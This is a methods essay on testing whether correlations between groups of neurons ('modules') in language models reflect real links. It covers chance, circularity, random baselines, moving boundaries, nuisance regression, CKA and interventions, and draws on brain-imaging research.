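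More data reduces this problem. With 50,000 independent tokens, the same procedure would give a correlation of about 0.04 instead of 0.66. Recording a language model on more text is easier than scanning a brain, so researchers can often reduce the part of the correlation that is due to chance.

Circularity can also make the links between modules look too weak. A clustering algorithm tends to move any unit that correlates strongly with another module into that module, so the only links left between modules are those it couldn't remove. A low correlation between two modules drawn from the data is therefore poor evidence that two functions are separate in the model.

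The heatmap that Yu and colleagues present as clear visual evidence of separate modules would show some contrast even if the data were noise. It shows strong activation where each group of neurons meets its own group of samples and weak activation elsewhere, but the algorithm had assigned the neurons and samples to make activation in those places as strong as possible. *Multi-view fnirs identifies neurophysiological subtypes in post-stroke aphasia* (2026), a brain-imaging study of people with language problems after a stroke, is more careful. It compares groups of patients on measurements that overlap with those used to form the groups, and it treats the differences as a description and not as independent validation.

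Held-out data deals with the part of the problem that is due to chance. The researcher draws the boundaries on one set of texts, fixes them, and computes the correlations on another. *Anatomy of Post-Training* does this by building its clusters on a separate corpus and leaving them unchanged in the later analysis, so they are effectively predefined for that analysis.

Yu and colleagues also tested their modules on unseen samples, which is better evidence than the heatmap. They described each sample only by how strongly it activates each module, then trained a simple classifier to predict its category, such as mathematics or translation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on unseen samples was 60% with 5 modules, 75% with 10, and 82% with either 15 or 20. So the modules contain information about the text. But five ordinary clustering methods reached between 77% and 80% with 20 modules,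 so the test is weak evidence for these particular boundaries.

Sun and colleagues wrote a description of each of their parcels and used it to predict which held-out texts would activate the parcel most. These predictions were more accurate than those based on descriptions of random clusters, a difference that is hard to explain by chance alone.

Another way to avoid circularity is to test modules on a property that wasn't used to define them. Li, Michaud and colleagues grouped features into lobes using only their joint activity, then checked whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions in activation space. They do, and the match was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels. This rules out chance, but with 16,000 features even a modest relation would be highly statistically significant. The two properties also aren't fully independent, because features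 with similar directions tend to respond to the same activations.

Held-out data can't show that a shared component is meaningful or that module boundaries fall in natural places. If modules correlate because of token position, they will do so in new texts too. For boundaries, suppose a layer's units tile a circle, the way place cells tile a room, so that each unit has a preferred angle and two units correlate at the cosine of the angle between them. The circle has no natural divisions, but an analyst who cuts it into 12 modules of 30 degrees will still find a within-module consistency of 0.98, a unit-level correlation of 0.85 between neighbouring modules and one of −0.98 between opposite modules. These figures will hold up on any amount of new text. They will also stay the same if the analyst shifts every boundary by 15 degrees, which moves half of each module's units into the neighbouring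 module.

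## How can a researcher test whether a link between modules is real?

A link between modules can hold up on new text and still come from a nuisance component or a few misplaced units, so a researcher needs checks for these explanations as well as for chance. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, which reuse recorded activations, and to end with those that change a module while the model is running.

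### Three numbers to report

Two modules of 100 units can have a correlation of 0.67 whether their units are almost unrelated or closely related. The first case could have a within-module consistency of 0.05 and a unit-level correlation of 0.04, and the second a consistency of 0.5 and a unit-level correlation of 0.34. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the researcher reports module size, within-module consistency and unit-level correlation beside every module-level correlation.

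These numbers cost almost nothing to compute. If the units are standardised, the unit-level correlation equals the covariance of the two module averages, so nobody has to go through all the pairs. The consistency of a module of n units follows from the variance v of its average:

c = (nv − 1) / (n − 1)

For two modules of 5,000 units, two variances and one covariance replace 25 million correlations between the modules and about as many within them.

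All three numbers are summaries, so they can't distinguish a weak relation among all the units from a strong relation among a few. A histogram of the correlations for a sample of pairs helps distinguish these cases, but neither the histogram nor the three numbers show whether the shared component is meaningful.

### Random modules of the same size

Next, the researcher estimates the correlation that grouping alone would produce. They shuffle the units within each layer, assign them to modules of the original sizes, recompute the correlation, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. If k of the 1,000 random groupings produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,001. Shuffling across layers would be a mistake because differences between layers would then affect the comparison.

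Similar comparisons exist in other research. Bottino, Lucignani and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Stability of Functional Networks*, mention brain-imaging studies that use random regions as a baseline for a fixed atlas. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, chose subsets of neurons that preserve the most information about a layer's activity, then tested them against random subsets of equal size. On images of handwritten digits, networks cut down to the chosen neurons predicted better than networks cut down to random ones, most clearly when few neurons remained. (They discarded the other neurons and didn't average anything.)

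Random regrouping can also lead a researcher to dismiss a real link. Suppose most pairs of units in a model correlate at 0.02. Modules A and B have 100 units each and a consistency of 0.3, and units in A correlate with units in B at 0.1. The formula for module averages gives a correlation of 0.33 between A and B, and 0.67 between random modules of the same size. A researcher who compared only these two figures would reject the link between A and B, even though their units correlate five times as strongly as the background. The random modules correlate more because they are much more heterogeneous than A and B.

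Researchers should therefore also compare unit-level correlations, which here are 0.1 for the real modules and 0.02 for the random ones. They can also compare A's link to B with A's links to other modules similar to B in size and consistency.

A link stronger than those between random groupings depends on which units are in the modules. But it could still come from a few stray units, or from a confounding variable that affects these two modules more than others. For example, both might contain many neurons that track token position.

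### Moving the boundaries

A researcher can measure the zoning and scale effects directly by repeating the analysis with different boundaries and different numbers of modules. Bottino and colleagues did this for brain networks, using scans of 110 healthy people and two atlases, with 64 and 150 regions. For each person, they made 100 altered versions of each atlas by enlarging a random 30% of the regions and shrinking their neighbours to make room. They set the changes so that region sizes varied by about 10%, which is near the low end of the variation between people found in an earlier study (11% to 49%, depending on the region).

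They then recomputed 27 measures of network structure. The average number of steps between regions was among the most stable measures, and two measures of how central a region is (Katz and Bonacich centrality) were the least stable. Several measures became less stable when the researchers kept only stronger links. They didn't examine whether the correlations themselves were stable.

Their method is useful because it ties the size of the changes to a realistic amount of error. Neurons have no neighbouring regions, so a researcher could instead rerun the grouping method on different texts, note which units change modules, and move those units. For predefined modules, a researcher could try other reasonable groupings, such as sets of heads instead of single heads.

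Different partitions contain different modules, so it isn't always obvious which links to compare. Geerligs and Henson (2016), in *Functional connectivity and structural covariance between regions of interest can be measured*, solved this for brain atlases by giving every pair of voxels the correlation of the regions that contain them. They could then compare any two atlases voxel by voxel, and the same approach works for neurons.

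Researchers should report the median and range of the correlation over all the partitions they tried, and the share of partitions that gave a correlation of the same sign. They should also allow for module size. With a unit-level correlation of 0.04 and a consistency of 0.05, halving the modules from 100 units to 50 lowers their correlation from 0.67 to 0.58 even if nothing else changes, so a drop of that size isn't a sign of an unstable link.

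Agreement between partitions is weaker evidence that a link is real if the partitions are similar. A nuisance component present in every unit will also produce a link, wherever the researcher draws the boundaries.

### Dropping units

If a link depends on a few units in the wrong module, it should disappear when the researcher removes them. In the earlier example, A contained ten stray units that belonged in B, and they produced a correlation of 0.58. Dropping any one of them lowers the correlation to 0.55, while dropping any one of A's other 90 units raises it to 0.59. No single unit has a large effect, but the ten stray units clearly differ from the rest.

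A researcher can rank A's units by their covariance with B's average. The mean of these values is the covariance of the two module averages, so each unit's share of the link is easy to calculate. In this example, ten stray units account for all of it, and removing them reduces the correlation to zero. If the same link had been spread evenly over A's 100 units, removing any ten would have lowered the correlation only from 0.58 to 0.56. Dropping ten units at random won't reveal the problem, because the batch will contain only about one stray unit and the correlation will stay around 0.56.

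Removing the units that correlate most with B will usually weaken the link somewhat, because some of them rank highly by chance. To avoid this bias, the researcher can rank the units on half of the texts, drop the highest-ranked ones, and measure the correlation on the other half.

If a link between A and B depends on ten units in A, those ten may really interact with B, but then the finding applies to them and not to A as a whole. If they correlate much more strongly with B's units than with the rest of A, they are probably in the wrong module.

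### Taking out a shared component

If the researcher suspects a particular nuisance, such as token position or the norm of the residual stream, the usual remedy is regression, the straight-line correction that Li and colleagues applied to attention heads. What remains is the partial correlation

(r − r_Ag r_Bg) / √( (1 − r_Ag²)(1 − r_Bg²) )

where r is the original correlation between A and B, and r_Ag and r_Bg are their correlations with the nuisance g. If A and B correlate at 0.67 and each correlates at 0.8 with token position, the partial correlation is only 0.08. If each correlates at 0.2 with token position, it is 0.66.

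Often the researcher hasn't measured the nuisance. Brain researchers long dealt with this by estimating it from the scan itself, which led to a dispute relevant to anyone who wants to subtract a model's average activity.

Breathing, heartbeat and head movement affect the fMRI signal throughout the brain. To reduce these effects, some researchers use global signal regression, in which they average the signal over all voxels and regress this average out of each one. Several studies that used this method, including an influential one from 2005, reported that the resting brain is organised into two large networks, one of which becomes less active as the other becomes more active.

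In 2009, Murphy, Birn and colleagues argued in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations* that regressing out the global signal had probably produced the negative correlations. The global signal is the average of all the voxels, so the slopes from the regressions average 1. The residuals, which are what is left of each voxel's signal, therefore add up to zero at every moment, and when one rises, the others must fall by the same total amount. This means that each residual's covariances with all the others add up to minus its own variance. With only two voxels, the residuals always correlate at −1, whatever the original signals were.

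Murphy and colleagues say that a voxel's correlations with all the others can't add up to more than zero, but their argument only proves this for covariances. If a few voxels have much larger residuals than the rest, the correlations can add up to more than zero.

They also tested the correction on real scans. In 12 people at rest, they looked for voxels whose correlation with a region towards the back of the brain was below −0.35. Such voxels made up at most 0.59% of anyone's brain before the correction and 5.1% on average after it. In another experiment, eight people watched a flashing checkerboard. In most conditions, they also held their breath at set times, which raises the signal across the brain. If the correction had removed only the effect of breathing, the corrected maps would have looked the same in every condition, but they differed greatly.

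Another paper from 2009, led by Michael Fox, confirmed the mathematics but found that the correction couldn't explain several features of the opposing networks. Murphy and Fox, from the two sides of the debate, later wrote a joint review, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity MRI* (2017). They agree that the correction forces some correlations to be negative but doesn't determine which ones, or whether the same ones will be negative in different people. Some studies also found negative correlations without the correction.

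They also agree that the global signal contains real brain activity as well as nuisance signals, so whether to remove it depends on the question. They compare it to studying ripples on a pond on a windy day, where a researcher should remove the movement common to the whole surface to find where a pebble landed, but keep it to find the wind's direction. Running the analysis with and without the correction is useful, but they warn that a result found only with the correction isn't necessarily an artefact.

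Subtracting the average of all modules in a language model has the same side effect, and it is stronger when there are few modules. If ten modules are unrelated and equally variable, regressing out their average leaves a mean correlation of −0.11 between them, compared with −0.01 for 100 modules. Token position and the norm of the residual stream aren't averages of the modules, so regressing them out doesn't force the correlations to be negative in this way. It seems better to start with measured nuisance variables like these.

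Linear regression can miss part of a nuisance variable's effect. If units are unusually active only on the first few tokens, subtracting each unit's average activation at each position works better. Regression can also remove meaningful signal. If the code samples in a dataset are longer than the chat messages, regressing out token position will also remove some of the units' response to code.

### Comparing whole patterns

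Averaging across a module's units keeps only their overall level of activity. Other measures compare the full pattern of activity across the units, so units of opposite sign don't cancel.

Geerligs and Henson tested distance correlation, which doesn't require averaging the voxels in a region. For every pair of time points, it measures how far apart a region's two patterns of voxel activity are. Two regions give two tables of distances. After subtracting row and column averages from each table, it measures how well the tables match. A high value means that time points with similar patterns in one region tend to have similar patterns in the other.

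In one of Geerligs and Henson's simulations, each region consisted of two halves with exactly opposite activity. The Pearson correlation between the region averages detected no link, but distance correlation was as high as it was for uniform regions. They then compared the two measures in 214 people, each scanned twice, using three sets of regions. With distance correlation, a person's overall pattern of links was more similar between the two scans, by 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations depending on the set of regions. Results also agreed better between people and between sets of regions. When Geerligs and Henson applied distance correlation to region averages, the links were almost identical to the Pearson ones, so the benefit came from using the whole pattern of activity within each region rather than from detecting curved relations.

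A measure can be more reliable without being more accurate, because some errors repeat from one scan to the next. Head motion could cause such errors if some people move more than others in every scan. People who moved their heads more had slightly higher distance correlations (the mean correlation with head motion was 0.12, compared with −0.01 for Pearson correlations).

Distance correlation has other drawbacks. It doesn't show whether a relation is positive or negative. Noise that differs from voxel to voxel lowers it more than it lowers a correlation between averages. Distance correlation is also too high for unrelated regions when each time point resembles the one before, which could matter for language models because neighbouring tokens are related. The simplest version also depends on the number of voxels, but Geerligs and Henson used one that corrects for this.

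Canonical correlation instead finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly with each other. With so many weights to choose, it finds strong correlations even in noise. For two unrelated modules of 100 units each, the best correlation is typically about 0.6 with 1,000 independent tokens and always 1 with 200 tokens or fewer. A researcher can remove this bias by choosing the weights on one set of texts and computing the correlation on another.

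Centred kernel alignment (CKA) resembles distance correlation, but compares tables of similarities between tokens instead of distances. The simplest version, linear CKA, can also be written in terms of the correlations between units. For standardised units it is

CKA = Σ r(aᵢ, bⱼ)² / √( Σ r(aᵢ, aₖ)² × Σ r(bⱼ, bₗ)² )

where the first sum runs over all pairs with one unit in each module, and the other two run over all pairs within A and within B, including each unit with itself. Squaring prevents positive and negative correlations from cancelling and gives weak correlations very little influence.

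The table shows these measures for three invented pairs of modules from earlier sections. The examples assume 100 units per module and enough tokens to make the effects of chance negligible.

| | Correlation of averages | Best canonical correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint component in every unit (0.04 between modules, 0.05 within) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Ten of A's units belong in B | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
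| Half of A's units have the opposite sign | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Both alternatives find the link that averaging hides in the last row. Canonical correlation makes the problem of stray units worse, because it can put all of A's weight on the ten stray units. CKA reduces but doesn't eliminate the influence of a faint component. With the same correlations and 5,000 units per module, the CKA in the first row would rise from 0.13 to 0.59. Unless the researcher uses a corrected version, CKA is also too high when there are few tokens. For two modules of 100 units each, all unrelated, it is about 0.5 with 100 tokens and 0.09 with 1,000. Comparing with random modules is therefore just as necessary for CKA as for averages.

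Linear CKA and distance correlation can also give different results when activation size varies. If every activation in both modules doubles on the same tokens but no two units are correlated, linear CKA is zero, while distance correlation detects a relation. A researcher who considers activation size a nuisance should remove it before using distance correlation.

### Changing one module and watching the other

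A link that passes all these checks may only mean that A and B receive the same input. To find out whether A affects B, a researcher has to change A and measure B. This test only works if B comes later in the model than A. Neurons in the same MLP layer don't receive each other's outputs, so changing some of them can't affect the others while the model processes a text. A correlation between two modules in that layer must come from something they both receive.

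The size of the effect also matters. If the system is roughly linear and raising A by one standard deviation raises B by 0.05 standard deviations, A's influence contributes only 0.05 to a correlation of 0.67, and the rest comes from shared inputs.

Changing an average is ambiguous, however, because many different changes to the units produce the same average. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates this problem with total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the paper's made-up numbers, a person with a medium total has an 80% chance of heart disease if LDL is high and HDL is low, but a 10% chance if the reverse is true. A trial of one diet would not reveal that another diet with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural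 Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that real trials produced contradictory results for this reason.

The ambiguity disappears if only the total matters. In a second version of the example, a medium total gives a 30% chance of heart disease however the person reached it. But the effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, remains ambiguous. Likewise, an average over A's neurons could be enough to predict what happens to B but not to a third module.

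Rubenstein and colleagues studied linear systems in which one group of units drives another. They proved that a model containing only the two groups' averages correctly predicts the results of interventions if every unit in the first group has the same total effect on the second.

Real modules are unlikely to meet this condition. Suppose A has 100 neurons. Raising a neuron's activation by 1 raises B's summed activation by 0.5 for half of these neurons and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half. A's average can be raised by 1 in at least three ways. Raising every neuron by 1 raises B's sum by 10. Raising only the first half, by 2 each, raises B's sum by 50. Raising only the second half, by 2 each, lowers B's sum by 30.

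*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) argues that any claim about the effect of an aggregate assumes some rule for dividing a change among its components, even if nobody states the rule. It studies social-science measures such as years of education, which combines many kinds of schooling with different effects on income. Purely observational comparisons have a related problem, because comparing different values of an aggregate can mean comparing mismatched components, as *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) warns. For example, tokens where A's average is high may activate different neurons from tokens where it is low.

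The general standard for a coarse description is causal abstraction. Barez and colleagues explain that a high-level description is correct if intervening on it has the same effects as the corresponding intervention on the underlying system. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the match is exact only if it holds for every low-level intervention under consideration. An exact match therefore rules out merging two states that have different effects later on. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) call this requirement the abstract invariance condition in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation, but cites work arguing that it isn't sufficient.

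Xia and Bareinboim also propose a way to use coarse descriptions that violate the condition. In their example, an analyst groups two insurance plans together as "cheap", although one pays 90% of claims and the other 10%. They suggest treating "cheap" as a mixture of the two plans, so the answer depends on the mixture. A cheap plan pays 74% of claims if it comes from one company and 26% if it comes from the other, because the companies sell the two plans in different proportions.

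Researchers can similarly replace A's activations with ones recorded on other tokens where A's average was higher, instead of adding the same amount to every neuron in A. This keeps the combinations of activations realistic, but the result applies only to the kinds of token they sampled. They should also raise the average in several other ways and report how much B's response varies. If it hardly varies, the average is a reasonable summary of A for predicting B.

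### The checks applied to one pair

Suppose an analyst has a module of 100 neurons in layer 10 labelled "dates" and another of 100 neurons in layer 14 labelled "past tense". Over 50,000 tokens, the modules correlate at 0.67. Both have a consistency of 0.05, and the unit-level correlation is 0.04. Averaging has greatly amplified the correlation, but this isn't evidence for or against a real link. The table gives invented results for the remaining checks.

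| Check | Result that supports the link | Result that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random groupings within each layer | Unit-level correlation averages 0.005 and module-level 0.33 | Unit-level correlation averages 0.04 and module-level 0.67 |
| 20 other reasonable partitions | Module-level correlation between 0.55 and 0.70 | Module-level correlation between 0.05 and 0.70 |
| Dropping the ten most influential "dates" neurons | Correlation of 0.64 on other texts | Correlation of 0.05 on other texts |
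| Regressing out token position | Partial correlation of 0.66 | Partial correlation of 0.08 |
| Linear CKA | 0.13, compared with under 0.01 for random modules | 0.13, the same as for random modules |
| Raising the "dates" average by one standard deviation in five ways | "Past tense" rises by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations each time | "Past tense" doesn't change, or rises in some cases and falls in others |

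The analyst should decide what counts as a pass before running the checks. If the link fails only when the ten neurons are removed, the analyst can still report a relation between those ten and the "past tense" module. If it fails only when the effect of token position is removed, both modules track position, and the labels "dates" and "past tense" don't explain why they correlate. If it passes every check except the intervention, which leaves "past tense" unchanged, the two modules probably respond to the same thing in the text, such as historical writing. The analyst could then say that the modules tend to be active together, but not that one drives the other.
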